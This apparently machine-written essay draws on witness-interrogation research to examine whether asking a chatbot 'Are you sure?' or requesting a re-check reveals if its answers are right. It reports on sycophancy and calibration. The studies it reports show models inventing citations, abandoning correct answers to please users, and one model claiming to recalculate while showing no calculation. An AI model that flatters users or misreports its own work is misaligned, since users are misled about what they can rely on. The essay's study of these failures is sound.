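Some results for children are less bad. In a later experiment by Righarts and colleagues, which Coburn also reviews, children changed wrong answers somewhat more readily than right ones, though only five (7%) finished with better scores. Other work shows that repetition is not the main problem. Fogliati and Bussey interviewed children twice about a lesson on healthy eating. Those who were asked ordinary questions again were as accurate the second time as the first, while those who were cross-examined in the second interview changed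 more answers.

The best evidence for Wigmore's view comes from the same two researchers. In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, Fogliati and Bussey (2015) staged an event for 149 children aged about six to nine. They coached some to accuse an adult of something the children had not seen, and others to deny something they had seen. A third group saw the misdeed and was not coached. Most of the coached children lied in the first interview, and cross-examination got more of them to tell the truth than a second ordinary interview did. But it also led uncoached children to retract true accusations, and made children less accurate about neutral events.

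A court does not know whether a child's accusation is true. Suppose, to use invented figures, that cross-examination leads 60% of children who make a false accusation to withdraw it. If it also leads 60% of truthful accusers to withdraw, the court learns nothing from a withdrawal. The court therefore needs to know both rates. Stories about chatbots that admitted to inventing a citation when pressed lack the same comparison, because the user rarely goes on to press them about real citations.

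### Watching a witness under pressure

Cross-examination might help a jury by giving it more to judge, even if the witness's answers stay the same. In *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022) point out that Wigmore had liars in mind, whereas eyewitnesses who pick out the wrong person are usually honest. An honest but mistaken witness isn't hiding anything that a lawyer could expose.

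Researchers showed 128 people a video of a man switching bags at an airport and asked them to pick him out from a set of photographs. For half of the witnesses, the man's photograph was missing, so anyone they picked was the wrong person. The experimenter then told some witnesses "Good job! You got the guy", whether or not they had. In a filmed cross-examination, most of the witnesses who had been praised conceded that the praise might have influenced their testimony. Another 128 people judged the films. Those who saw the cross-examination were no better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones than those who didn't.

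The damage from the praise is clearer in the earlier experiment on which this one built. Viewers believed 70% of accurate witnesses and 36% of mistaken ones when nobody had praised the witnesses, but about 63% of each when the experimenter had. The praise, a single sentence, reduced the likelihood ratio of a convincing performance from about 1.9 to about 1.

However, Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe a 1979 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which adversarial questioning, with short answers and the occasional false premise, did help viewers tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Nobody had inflated those witnesses' confidence beforehand. It seems that hard questions can make an existing difference between accurate and mistaken witnesses easier to see, but can't restore that difference once inflated confidence has removed it.

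### Yield and shift

The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson devised a standard test of how far a person gives way under questioning. *Reducing interrogative suggestibility* (Szpitalak and Polczyk, 2020) used a version in which an interviewer reads out a short story about a couple who save a boy from a bicycle accident. The listener recalls the story straight away and again after about 50 minutes. The interviewer then asks 20 questions, 15 of them misleading. One is whether the couple had a dog or a cat, although the story mentions no pets. The *yield* score is the number of misleading questions that the listener answers in line with the suggestion.

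Next, the interviewer firmly tells every listener, however well they did, that they have made a number of errors, must go through all the questions again, and should try to be more accurate. The *shift* score is the number of answers, out of 20, that clearly change. The test counts changes in any direction, so a high shift score doesn't show that the listener found mistakes.

According to Gudjonsson's theory, people accept an interviewer's suggestions when they are unsure of the answer, think the interviewer is acting in good faith, and believe they ought to know the answer. An interviewer can also imply criticism by being unfriendly or just by repeating a question.

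People sometimes give way to an interviewer without changing their belief. In one study that Szpitalak and Polczyk review, researchers asked people afterwards where each detail had come from. Those who had gone along with a suggestion often knew that it came from the questions and not from the story, especially when they had changed their answer after criticism. In these cases, they still had the original memory and gave the new answer as a concession to the interviewer.

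Their own experiment shows that a questioner can make people firmer just as easily. Among 145 participants, those who wrote about their greatest achievements and then received made-up praise for their memory had lower yield and shift scores. Those told instead that they were independent thinkers shifted less but yielded as much as before. Neither treatment improved anyone's memory of the story.

### Why liars can be consistent

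Lawyers and detectives look for inconsistencies between a witness's statements, but research suggests that some kinds of inconsistency matter much more than others. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* (Dianiska and Meissner, 2023) reports results from Gilbert and Fisher, who interviewed people twice about a short film of a mock crime. *That's not what you said the first time* (Stanley and Benjamin, 2016) used a simpler task that avoids arguments over what counts as a single detail. Students looked at 60 pictures of objects and then listed them from memory more than once.

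| Detail | Accuracy in Gilbert and Fisher | Accuracy in Stanley and Benjamin (two experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Given both times | 95% | 91% and 87% |
| Given first, then omitted | 93% | 73% and 63% |
| Added the second time | 87% | 72% and 69% |
| Contradicted | 49% | – |

Lawyers are especially suspicious of details that a witness adds late, but in Gilbert and Fisher's study most such details were true, and 98% of witnesses added at least two. Stanley and Benjamin's explanation is that what a person recalls depends partly on the cues around them at the time, which vary from one occasion to the next. They found that late additions were about as accurate as details that people gave at first and then left out. Students with more inconsistencies were also less accurate on the items they did repeat. Gilbert and Fisher found only a weak link of this kind, too small to rule out chance.

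Contradictions are different because two incompatible statements can't both be true. If the 49% counts both versions, it is close to the maximum of 50%. A contradiction is firm evidence of an error, but someone still has to find out which version is wrong.

In several experiments by Granhag and Strömwall, liars were at least as consistent across interviews as people telling the truth. The usual explanation is that liars know people listen for contradictions, so they memorise a story and repeat it, while truthful people reconstruct the event from memory each time and make small mistakes. If so, a perfectly consistent story is no evidence of honesty, and may be slight evidence against it.

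Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, tried to make repetition harder. Half of 48 criminology students stole a wallet from a seminar room. The other half spent the time in an office playing Tetris, doing arithmetic, looking up "dinosaur" on Wikipedia and watching part of a documentary. All 48 then had to convince an interviewer that they had been in the office. To prepare, the thieves could ask an experimenter anything about the innocent students' tasks. They asked 215 questions, but only five were about incidental details such as the Homer Simpson poster on the wall.

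The interviewer asked for quick answers to 16 specific questions, half about the main activities and half about incidental details. A week later, without warning, a different interviewer asked the same questions. The thieves gave the same answer both times in 71% of cases, against 89% for the innocent students. Statistical analysis of the answers gave these results:

| Basis for sorting the thieves from the innocent | Correctly sorted |
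|---|---|
| Interviewers' own judgement | 54% |
| Consistency between interviews | 69% |
| Evasive answers, such as "I don't know" | 88% |
| Accuracy against the known facts | 100% |

The researchers partly defeated the repeat strategy, but checking for consistency still sorted the students far less well than comparing their answers with the real office. The interviewers, who had no training and did not know the facts, did little better than chance. The perfect score needs replication because it comes from a single experiment with 48 people. A liar who had visited the office would also have been harder to catch.

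Masip and colleagues expected the thieves to be least consistent about incidental details, which the thieves would have to make up on the spot. Instead, the thieves repeated 76% of those answers and only 67% of their answers about the main activities. The researchers suggest that people who have to invent an answer may remember it and repeat it later, so someone can be consistent about a detail because they invented it.

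### Keeping back what the questioner knows

The interviewers would have done better if they had known about the poster and not mentioned it. Police have a method based on this idea, called the Strategic Use of Evidence. Masip and colleagues describe it as a way to expose contradictions between a guilty suspect's statement and the evidence police already have.

Suppose a camera filmed a suspect's car outside a shop on the night of a burglary. If the detective begins by showing the picture, a guilty suspect can invent a reason for being there that may sound just like an innocent suspect's true one. If the detective first asks where the suspect was and who else uses the car, an innocent person will probably mention the shop, while a guilty person who doesn't know about the camera may deny having been near it. Comparing the suspect's account with the picture then separates guilty from innocent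 suspects much better than judging their manner does, because a guilty suspect had no chance to fit the story to the picture. The method can still fail because innocent people forget where they have been and sometimes hide things unconnected with the crime. It also requires the detective to have the evidence before the interview starts.

Judge Bezuidenhout did much the same with ChatGPT when she entered a citation that she already knew was missing from the law reports.

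### Which of these conditions hold for a chatbot

A chatbot was not present at the events it describes. A follow-up question can still bring out more of what it learned in training, but if it invented a court case, it has nothing more to recall and can still name a judge. An honest human witness would often admit not knowing. TsviBT observes that people usually admit ignorance of specialised subjects when they have no reason to look knowledgeable, and that models, at least in 2025, did so much less. In Masip and colleagues' experiment, a vague answer was a sign of lying, but "I don't know" is often the most reliable answer a chatbot can give, and a confident detail may be invented.

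Masip and colleagues relied on forgetting to expose the thieves who lied in their study, who had a week to forget details they had invented. In an ordinary chatbot conversation, every detail the model invents stays in the transcript, where the model can use it. Asking for quick answers doesn't help, because a model needs no more computation to produce a false middle name than a true one. Consistency within a conversation is therefore even weaker evidence from a chatbot than from a person. A contradiction still shows, as it does with a human witness, that at least one statement is wrong. The change in the passenger's name from George to Anish in *Varghese* was a clue of this kind.

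Detectives question suspects separately so that they can't copy each other's answers. A chatbot answering a second question in the same conversation still has its first answer available to copy.

Holding back a known fact works as well with a chatbot as with a suspect, provided that the user keeps the fact out of the conversation. Someone who writes "I can't find this case anywhere, is it real?" has already revealed it. However, the test establishes less about a chatbot. A suspect caught in one lie may have a motive to lie about the whole story, which gives the detective a reason to doubt the rest. A chatbot that confirms one nonexistent case has shown that it can make that kind of error. Estimating how often it does so would take many nonexistent cases, along with some real ones.

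The effect of pressure is harder to judge by analogy with human witnesses. People give way because they are unsure, trust the questioner and feel that they ought to know the answer. A model might also give way, even without these feelings, because companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people may like replies that agree with them. Only experiments can show how often a model changes its answer when a user expresses doubt.

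## Asking "Are you sure?" and asking for a re-check

In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, researchers challenged the answers of ten language models on seven tasks with follow-ups such as "Are you sure?". The models changed their answers 46% of the time, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026). Also in 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic traced such changes partly to training. Human raters, and the automated systems that imitate them, sometimes rated an agreeable wrong answer above a correct one. A model's tendency to move toward what the user says or seems to want is now called *sycophancy*.

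Flip rates became the usual measure of sycophancy, but they are little help in deciding how far to trust a reply. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly and flip 46% of their answers when challenged. The first flips 46% of its right answers and 46% of its wrong ones, so a user learns nothing from whether it keeps an answer. The second flips 20% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. When it keeps an answer, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.15, or about 5.3, and the probability that the answer is right rises from 0.60 to 0.89.

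Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, come closer to giving the rates a user needs. They asked four models 200 hard maths and reasoning questions, then replied to each first answer with "Are you sure?" in one conversation and "You are wrong!" in another.

| Model | Right answers lost: "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost: "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers corrected: "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers corrected: "You are wrong!" |
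|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 | 14 of 169 | 7 of 31 | 11 of 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 | 30 of 133 | 6 of 67 | 11 of 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 | 93 of 131 | 10 of 69 | 11 of 69 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 | 14 of 73 | 12 of 127 | 18 of 127 |

Asking Gemini 3 Pro "Are you sure?" gave evidence about whether its answer was right. The model kept 167 right answers and at most 24 wrong ones, so keeping an answer had a likelihood ratio of at least 1.28 and raised the probability that it was right from 0.845 to at least 0.87. Changing an answer was much stronger evidence that the original was wrong, because the model changed at least 23% of its wrong answers and only 1% of its right ones, though that comparison rests on nine changed answers.

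When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers. The counts do not separate wrong answers that it kept from wrong answers that it replaced with other wrong ones, so it is impossible to tell whether keeping an answer was a sign that the answer was right. The experiment also had no condition in which the user just repeated the original question, so some of these changes may be ordinary random variation.

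In a different test, reported in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models on questions about health, law, history and similar subjects, and GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in only 0.8% of replies. The two tests used different questions and challenges, and this one recorded whether the model kept its claim, not whether the claim was right. A model's flip rate on hard maths is evidently a poor guide to its flip rate on everyday questions.

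An apology does not reliably show that the model has changed its answer either. The models in that study apologised in a third of their replies, but they kept the original claim in 59% of those.

### Four follow-ups to the same answers

People who question a chatbot's answer do at least four things: they repeat the question, agree with the answer, challenge it without offering an alternative, or supply an answer of their own. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) compared all four on identical first answers, mostly with small open models of 3 to 14 billion weights. In the central experiment, Tran gave 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways.

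| Follow-up | Wrong answers that became right (of 81) | Right answers that became wrong (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the question | 0 | 5 |
| Agreeing | 2 | 8 |
| Saying "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
| Stating the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Stating a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Saying the model is wrong and giving the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| Saying the model is wrong and giving a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

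(Most of the right answers that seem to turn wrong when the user states the correct one are scoring errors, according to Tran's checks.)

Challenging the model without suggesting an answer did the most damage for the least gain, turning about six right answers wrong for every error it corrected. The answer that the user typed steered the model's answers in a particular direction. Across the other models and question sets that Tran kept in the analysis, supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as repeating the question or agreeing with the model.

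This is a problem for anyone who says "I think it was 1912" and feels reassured when the chatbot agrees. In cases where either the user or the model was right, and the user simply stated an answer, Qwen2.5-7B gave up its own wrong answer for the user's right one in 57 of 81 cases (70%). It gave up its own right answer after hearing a wrong one in 77 of 119 (65%). The model's change of answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favor of the user being right. With the accusation added, the rates were 80% and 25%, for a ratio of about 3.2. Oddly, the model resisted wrong answers better when the user was ruder, but a user who wants the model's own evidence would do better to leave the suggested answer out of the question.

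### Errors that survive questioning

Tran next looked at what could repair a *persistent error*, a wrong answer that the model gives again when the user repeats the question. There were 81 of these for Qwen2.5-7B. Since repeating the question had corrected nothing, they were simply all of the model's first-turn errors, and not an especially stubborn selection. (One question appears twice, so there are 80 distinct ones.)

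Asking repeatedly repaired one error by the third turn, two by the fifth and three by the tenth. Neither a *fresh session*, a new conversation without the earlier transcript, nor an option to reply "ABSTAIN" repaired any. Supplying the correct answer repaired between 75% and 95% of the errors, depending on the phrasing.

These results are less dramatic than they sound, for three reasons. First, the request to answer again included the instruction "Do not change your answer unless you are sure you were wrong." Second, it didn't ask for any working, and Tran says that step-by-step reconsideration might do better. Third, Tran used *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. A fresh session repeats the same question, so greedy decoding should give the same answer almost automatically. Gupta and colleagues avoid greedy decoding in their experiments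 because it can make a model that gives way on 20% of random draws appear never to give way.

The pattern extends beyond one model. In Tran's preregistered replications, four models made between 61 and 230 persistent errors each. Under the main scoring method, no follow-up reached Tran's threshold of a 15% repair rate unless it contained an answer. The closest was an open-ended prompt, at about 10% for two of the models.

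Tran also replaced the user's correct answer with a sentence retrieved from documents about the question. The best sentence that contained the answer repaired 67–76% of persistent errors, while the best sentence without it repaired at most 12%. Sentences without the answer also made the four models abandon 22–70% of their correct answers. A follow-up that triggers a search can therefore help a lot or do harm, depending on what the search finds.

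### What the option to abstain revealed

Tran correctly concludes that the option to abstain does not undo persistent errors. The main results table lists a repair rate of 0.00 for that option. But the text also reports that the model abstained on 94% of its persistent errors and on 62% of the answers it had got right both times, and these figures matter more to a user.

If the model declines to abstain, the likelihood ratio is therefore

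(1 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.94) = 0.38 / 0.06 ≈ 6

The comparison covers 114 right answers and 81 wrong ones, leaving out five right answers that had changed when the user repeated the question. The model still answered, instead of abstaining, in about 43 of the 114 cases where it had been right and 5 of the 81 where it had been wrong. A user who saw it answer could therefore raise the probability that its original answer was right from 0.58 to about 0.90. Abstaining was much weaker evidence because the model abstained so often, in 62% of the cases where it had been right and 94% of those where it had been wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 0.66.

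So one of the most informative follow-ups in the experiment repaired no errors. A follow-up can provide evidence about a claim without correcting it, and a user who only wants to know whether to rely on the claim does not need the model to produce the right answer.

The ratio of six is rough because it depends on five errors. A 95% confidence interval for that 6% runs from about 3% to 14%, which puts the ratio between about 3 and 14. Tran reports the two abstention rates for this one small model and one set of trivia questions. A mistake learned in training can survive this test too, as five errors did here.

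### Stated and measured confidence

An option to abstain is an indirect question about confidence. Tran compares four more direct measures on the same conversations:

- *Stated confidence* is a number between 0 and 1 that the model writes when asked.
- *Likelihood* is the typical probability of the tokens in the answer. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is exp[(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n]. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give about 0.71.
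- A *probe* is a small statistical model that reads the language model's internal activity. Tran fitted it to predict whether first answers were right, then applied it unchanged to later turns.
- *P(True)* is the probability that the model assigns to "true" when offered a choice between calling its answer true and calling it false.

These measures did not rise and fall together, as they should if they all measured one underlying degree of belief. The table shows the average change in each measure for Qwen2.5-7B and how well each one ranks right answers above wrong ones. A ranking score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

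| Measure | Change after repeating the question | Change after "wrong" plus a wrong answer | Ranking of first answers | Ranking after that challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Likelihood | +0.14 | +0.02 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | +0.15 | −0.03 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | −0.26 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

When the user repeats the question, the answer's likelihood rises because the answer is already in the transcript, which makes its words easy to predict. Likelihood therefore partly measures how easily the model can copy itself. The probe's score also rises on wrong answers that the model keeps, so after a follow-up it tracks which answer the model has settled on better than it tracks the truth. On questions not used to fit the probe, this held for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not for four other models. P(True) hardly changes until the user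 contradicts the model with a specific alternative. In this model only, stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy was rising.

Of the four measures, ordinary users see only the model's stated confidence, which was nearly useless for ranking its first answers by how likely they were to be right. The other three measures ranked them quite well. The model therefore had information about which answers were right, but its stated confidence mostly didn't reflect it.

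Larger models do better, but the improvement is easy to overstate. Saadat and Nemzer asked models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 100, then added that number to the model's score if its answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 13,795, which they read as good calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. But Gemini gave 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, so it would have scored 13,800 by stating 100 every time. Its score fits both a model that separates its good answers from its bad ones and a model that is always certain. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower overall, but GPT-5.2 scored about 1,900 points more than it would have by always stating 100, and Claude about 1,700 more, so both must have stated more confidence, on average, in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

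*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) examines a harder kind of self-assessment. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving. Its probabilities were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as literal chances of success. In general, a good model's stated confidence is probably best used for ranking too. "90% sure" may well mean "surer than when I say 70%", but a user should not expect nine in ten such answers to be right.

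### How much depends on the wording

Tests of sycophancy often mix the follow-ups that Tran separates. Gupta and colleagues re-examined the SycEval benchmark, whose makers reported that models give in more when the user objects before the model answers than afterwards. In the benchmark's milder versions, however, only the early objection named an alternative answer. Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that named an answer and found that naming alone raised the rate at which small models followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points. With naming held equal, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

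Even the position of a formatting instruction can affect how often a model gives way. When the researchers moved a request for a one-letter answer from the objection to the original question, one model gave way 19 points more often and another about 8 points less often on the same 36 questions. Someone comparing the two models with a single template could have ranked either one higher, depending on the template.

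In the most extensive test of this kind, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations about 760,000 times across eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They ran the conversations with and without a single line of pushback so they could subtract the changes that happen anyway when a model answers twice. On 240 short moral dilemmas, a user stating the opposite opinion moved verdicts by 12 to 13 points on average, while asking "Are you sure?" moved them by no more than 3.

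Across ten of the models, the ranking by how much they gave way to a user's opinion had roughly zero correlation with the ranking by how much they gave way to a challenge. GPT-5 mini moved 38 points when the user was "fairly confident" of the opposite view, but only 5 when the user wrote "I don't think your answer is right." Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 13 points in the first case and 22 in the second. It therefore makes little sense to call one model more sycophantic than another without saying what the user does.

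Huang and Zhang also asked each model the same question many times beforehand. The models flipped nearly 40 points more often on dilemmas where their earlier answers had varied. A flip is therefore partly a sign that the original answer was a close call.

Asking for a yes or no can also mislead users. Under pressure, several models tended to answer "no" to both "Was this wrong?" and "Was this acceptable?", even though the two answers give opposite verdicts. Asking a model to restate its answer in full avoids this problem.

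### Asking the model to check its work

Unlike "Are you sure?", which prompts a reaction, "Check your calculation" gives the model a task. But Jie Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models rarely improved their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had eight open models of 3 to 120 billion weights solve problems in numbered steps and then judge their own solutions. If a model judged its solution wrong, it looked for the first faulty step and started again from there. The models flagged 68% of their wrong solutions and 33% of their right ones. A verdict of "correct" thus had a likelihood ratio of about 0.67/0.32, or 2.1, and a verdict of "wrong" favoured an error by about two to one. (These rates are averages over several rounds of checking, so the ratios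 are approximate.)

That is modest but useful evidence. Yet the revisions made the answers worse, breaking 10.9% of the right solutions and fixing only 6.2% of the wrong ones. Starting with 100 right and 100 wrong answers, a user would lose about eleven right answers and gain six. Even when the model correctly detects a mistake, its new answer is often wrong too. When a re-check ends in "I made a mistake," it is therefore sensible to trust the old answer less without adopting the new one.

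The majority of nine verdicts was hardly better than a single verdict. It caught 70% of the errors and passed 70% of the right answers. If the verdicts had been independent, the majority should have been right nearly 90% of the time.

In the same experiment, accuracy rose by 20–40% when an outside source told the models which solutions were wrong, so the models were better at repairing errors than at noticing them. Revision was especially harmful in two situations. It turned 51% of right answers into wrong ones when a model declared its solution wrong but could not find the faulty step, and 77% when the model ran out of attempts. Going back to the first answer in both situations was enough to make self-correction worthwhile overall. These results suggest that a user can get more out of a re-check by asking the model to point to the mistake and keeping the first answer if it cannot.

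Many current models also re-check their work in hidden reasoning before they answer. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label such checks in Qwen3-8B's mathematical reasoning and found that 85–95% of them confirmed the earlier step. That rate does not by itself show that the checks were poor, because a perfect checker would confirm nine steps in ten if nine in ten were right. Better evidence that they were poor is that suppressing the kinds of checks that had rarely found errors before shortened the reasoning by up to 20%, while accuracy stayed about the same.

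### Recalculating and pretending to

Huang and Zhang's other test shows what a good re-check looks like. They gave six models a small program that updates two numbers over many rounds, and asked whether one would end up above or below a threshold. Arithmetic determines the answer, so every change of answer is either a correction or a mistake.

When a user challenged Claude Sonnet 4.6, it usually redid the calculation in writing. The share of replies that showed working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% for most polite forms of pushback. Around nine in ten of the replies that showed working ended on the right answer, so the model gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones.

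Claude Haiku 4.5 often skipped the calculation. In one case, it correctly answered "smaller", and the user replied that they were fairly confident the answer was "larger". Haiku said it would recalculate "more carefully", but it showed no new calculation, gave a wrong value just above the threshold, and switched to "larger". Under this kind of pressure, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. After a plain "Are you sure?", it did the reverse, so even this model's changes of answer were some evidence of error when the user had not suggested an answer.

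Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's first answer with a complete derivation that was either correct or contained a single error that carried through to the wrong conclusion. After "Are you sure?", the model abandoned 4% of the correct derivations and corrected 38% of the faulty ones.

| Reply to "Are you sure?" | If the derivation is correct | If it is faulty | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
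| Holds | 96% | 62% | 1.5 |
| Flips | 4% | 38% | 0.11 |

A changed answer is strong evidence of a mistake here, at more than nine to one, but an unchanged answer is only weak evidence of correctness, because the model kept most of the faulty derivations when challenged. The written working was part of the reason. Sonnet 4.6 corrected a bare wrong value more often than the same value with a faulty derivation attached, by about 41 points after Huang and Zhang subtracted the changes that happened without a challenge. A long explanation in the transcript can therefore make a re-check less likely to expose an error.

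A user's agreement can also keep a model from correcting an error. When the user merely asked for a final answer, Sonnet 4.6 spontaneously corrected 11% of bare wrong values and Haiku 4.5 corrected 41%. These corrections almost disappeared when the user first endorsed the wrong value, so "Great, so just to confirm..." is a bad way to begin a check.

### Training models to check themselves

If self-checking is weak because companies have trained models mainly to produce answers, training them to judge answers might improve it. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Each model solved maths problems and then judged whether its own solutions were right. An answer key determined the reward, and the training examples contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model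 could not do well by approving every solution.

The researchers then tested how accurately the models judged solutions written by a different model.

| Size of model | Before training | Trained to solve problems | Trained to check its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 46% | 46% | 62% |
| 3 billion | 60% | 55% | 66% |
| 7 billion | 64% | 69% | 70% |

Training the models to check answers made them better checkers. It also made them about as good at solving problems as the models trained to solve them, with shorter working. Training on solving problems did not reliably improve checking. A chatbot's poor judgement of its own answers is therefore not inevitable. Still, a checker that is right 70% of the time, and errs equally often in both directions, is only about 2.3 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one. The improvement also depended on having an answer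 key during training, which doesn't exist for most questions people ask a chatbot.

Training a model to keep its answers under pressure is riskier. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four small models dropped a right answer because a user suggested a wrong one, and how often they corrected a wrong answer after reading a relevant reference note. Before further training, the models' average rates ranged from 17% to 74% for dropping right answers and from 54% to 64% for correcting wrong ones. The researchers then trained the models to keep right answers under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B dropped right answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also became about 50 percentage points less likely to correct itself when shown evidence. Training on both goals together reduced this conflict but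 did not remove it.

A low flip rate can therefore come from a model that distinguishes pressure from evidence, or from one that has learned to ignore both. The second model would look more trustworthy in conversation, but its sticking to an answer would be weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

### How far the findings reach

Most of the detailed experiments use small open models because researchers can inspect their internal activity and run them cheaply. Some of the results carry over to larger models. In Huang and Zhang's tests, as in Tran's, a user who names an answer has much more influence than one who only expresses doubt. Other results depend on the model. Tran's bare challenge overturned most of Qwen2.5-7B's right answers. "Are you sure?" did nearly as much harm to GPT-5.2's answers on hard maths but barely affected Gemini 3 Pro's on the same questions.

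The type of question probably matters as much as the size of the model. Sonnet 4.6 could correct an arithmetic error because the question contained everything it needed to redo the calculation. Tran's trivia questions depended on facts that the model had either retained from training or not, so it had nothing to recalculate. Asking for a re-check is therefore more likely to help with a tax calculation than with a court citation.

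Kelley, in *Study*, a University of Arizona press article, reports a much more favorable result. Four of seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected their errors every time they had a second chance. Kelley does not report how often the same models changed right answers to wrong ones when given that chance, so a changed answer could have been strong evidence that the first was wrong, or no evidence at all.

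There is less evidence about the newest models. Nine of the eleven models Huang and Zhang tested did little or no reasoning before answering, unlike many of the chatbots people use. The arithmetic test also revealed little about the strongest models, because they made too few errors to study. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got 22 of 24 questions right in a trial with 128 rounds of the program. GPT-6 Astra did not take the test.

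GPT-6 Astra reversed its verdict on the moral dilemmas only twice in 24,000 replays, both times after "Are you sure?". This is reassuring if the worry is sycophancy, but it makes the question almost useless for checking an answer, because a model that nearly always stands by its answer gives nearly the same reply whether it is right or wrong. The question may still expose an answer the model would not usually give. When the transcript contained a verdict that GPT-6 Astra itself reached in only a minority of attempts, it reversed that verdict in 8 of 44 free-form replies to "Are you sure?", though the sample is too small to rule out chance.

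## Follow-up questions that bring out something checkable

A user who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" gets its verdict on its own answer and must then decide how much to trust that verdict. A follow-up is more useful when it produces something the user can check, such as an argument laid out in steps, a specific detail to look up, a contradiction between two replies, or an answer to a question whose answer the user already knows. Each of these can give the user new evidence, which is the strongest argument for questioning a model within the conversation. The evidence comes from a different source in each case and can fail in a different way.

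### An argument the user can check

Suppose a chatbot states that 1,001 is not a prime number. If the user asks whether it is sure and it says yes, the user still has only the chatbot's word. If the user instead asks why and it replies that 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, the user can do the multiplication and confirm the claim without relying on the chatbot.

Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a hearer's belief. In *direct argumentative justification*, the hearer has good reason to believe the premises and to think they strongly support the conclusion. In *indirect argumentative justification*, the hearer can't assess the argument but infers from how well the speaker argues that the speaker knows the subject and is probably right. Goldman imagines a debate in which one expert rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other never rebuts anything. A listener who can't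 tell whether the rebuttals are true may still reasonably suspect that the first expert knows more.

Laypeople seldom get direct justification from experts, because most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that the listener cannot tell whether they are true. A chatbot is useful here because the user can keep asking it to break a step down, or to name the clause of the contract it relies on, until the user can judge the remaining steps.

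Indirect justification works poorly for chatbots. In Goldman's debate, the silent party is another expert, so the silence is some evidence that the other side is right. A layperson's failure to answer a chatbot is weaker evidence, because a layperson is a weak opponent. Goldman is also wary of quick, smooth replies, and there is more reason to be wary of them from chatbots. A human expert who answers an objection at once has probably met it before, whereas a language model can produce an invented answer as quickly as a true one. Goldman also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial legal systems. Chatbot companies have a similar incentive, because they sell a product whose replies people have to like.

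Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with replies from a fictional model. When a reply included an explanation, people relied on its answer more, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the reply had clickable sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Asking a chatbot to explain its answer can therefore make users more likely to rely on a wrong answer if they don't check the explanation.

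For a user who does check, the chatbot's reliability stops mattering. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener should believe the geologist more. But if both then present equally good technical cases, and the listener can follow them and confirms the references, the geologist's reputation adds very little. In the idealised case,

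P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

He compares this to a pavement that gets slippery when a sprinkler runs. The sprinkler is on for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery for 90% of the time that it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the probability of a slippery pavement at 9%. If they know that the sprinkler is on, they should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. Similarly, a user who has multiplied 7 × 11 × 13 learns nothing more by asking whether the chatbot is sure, and has no reason to doubt the result just because a chatbot suggested it.

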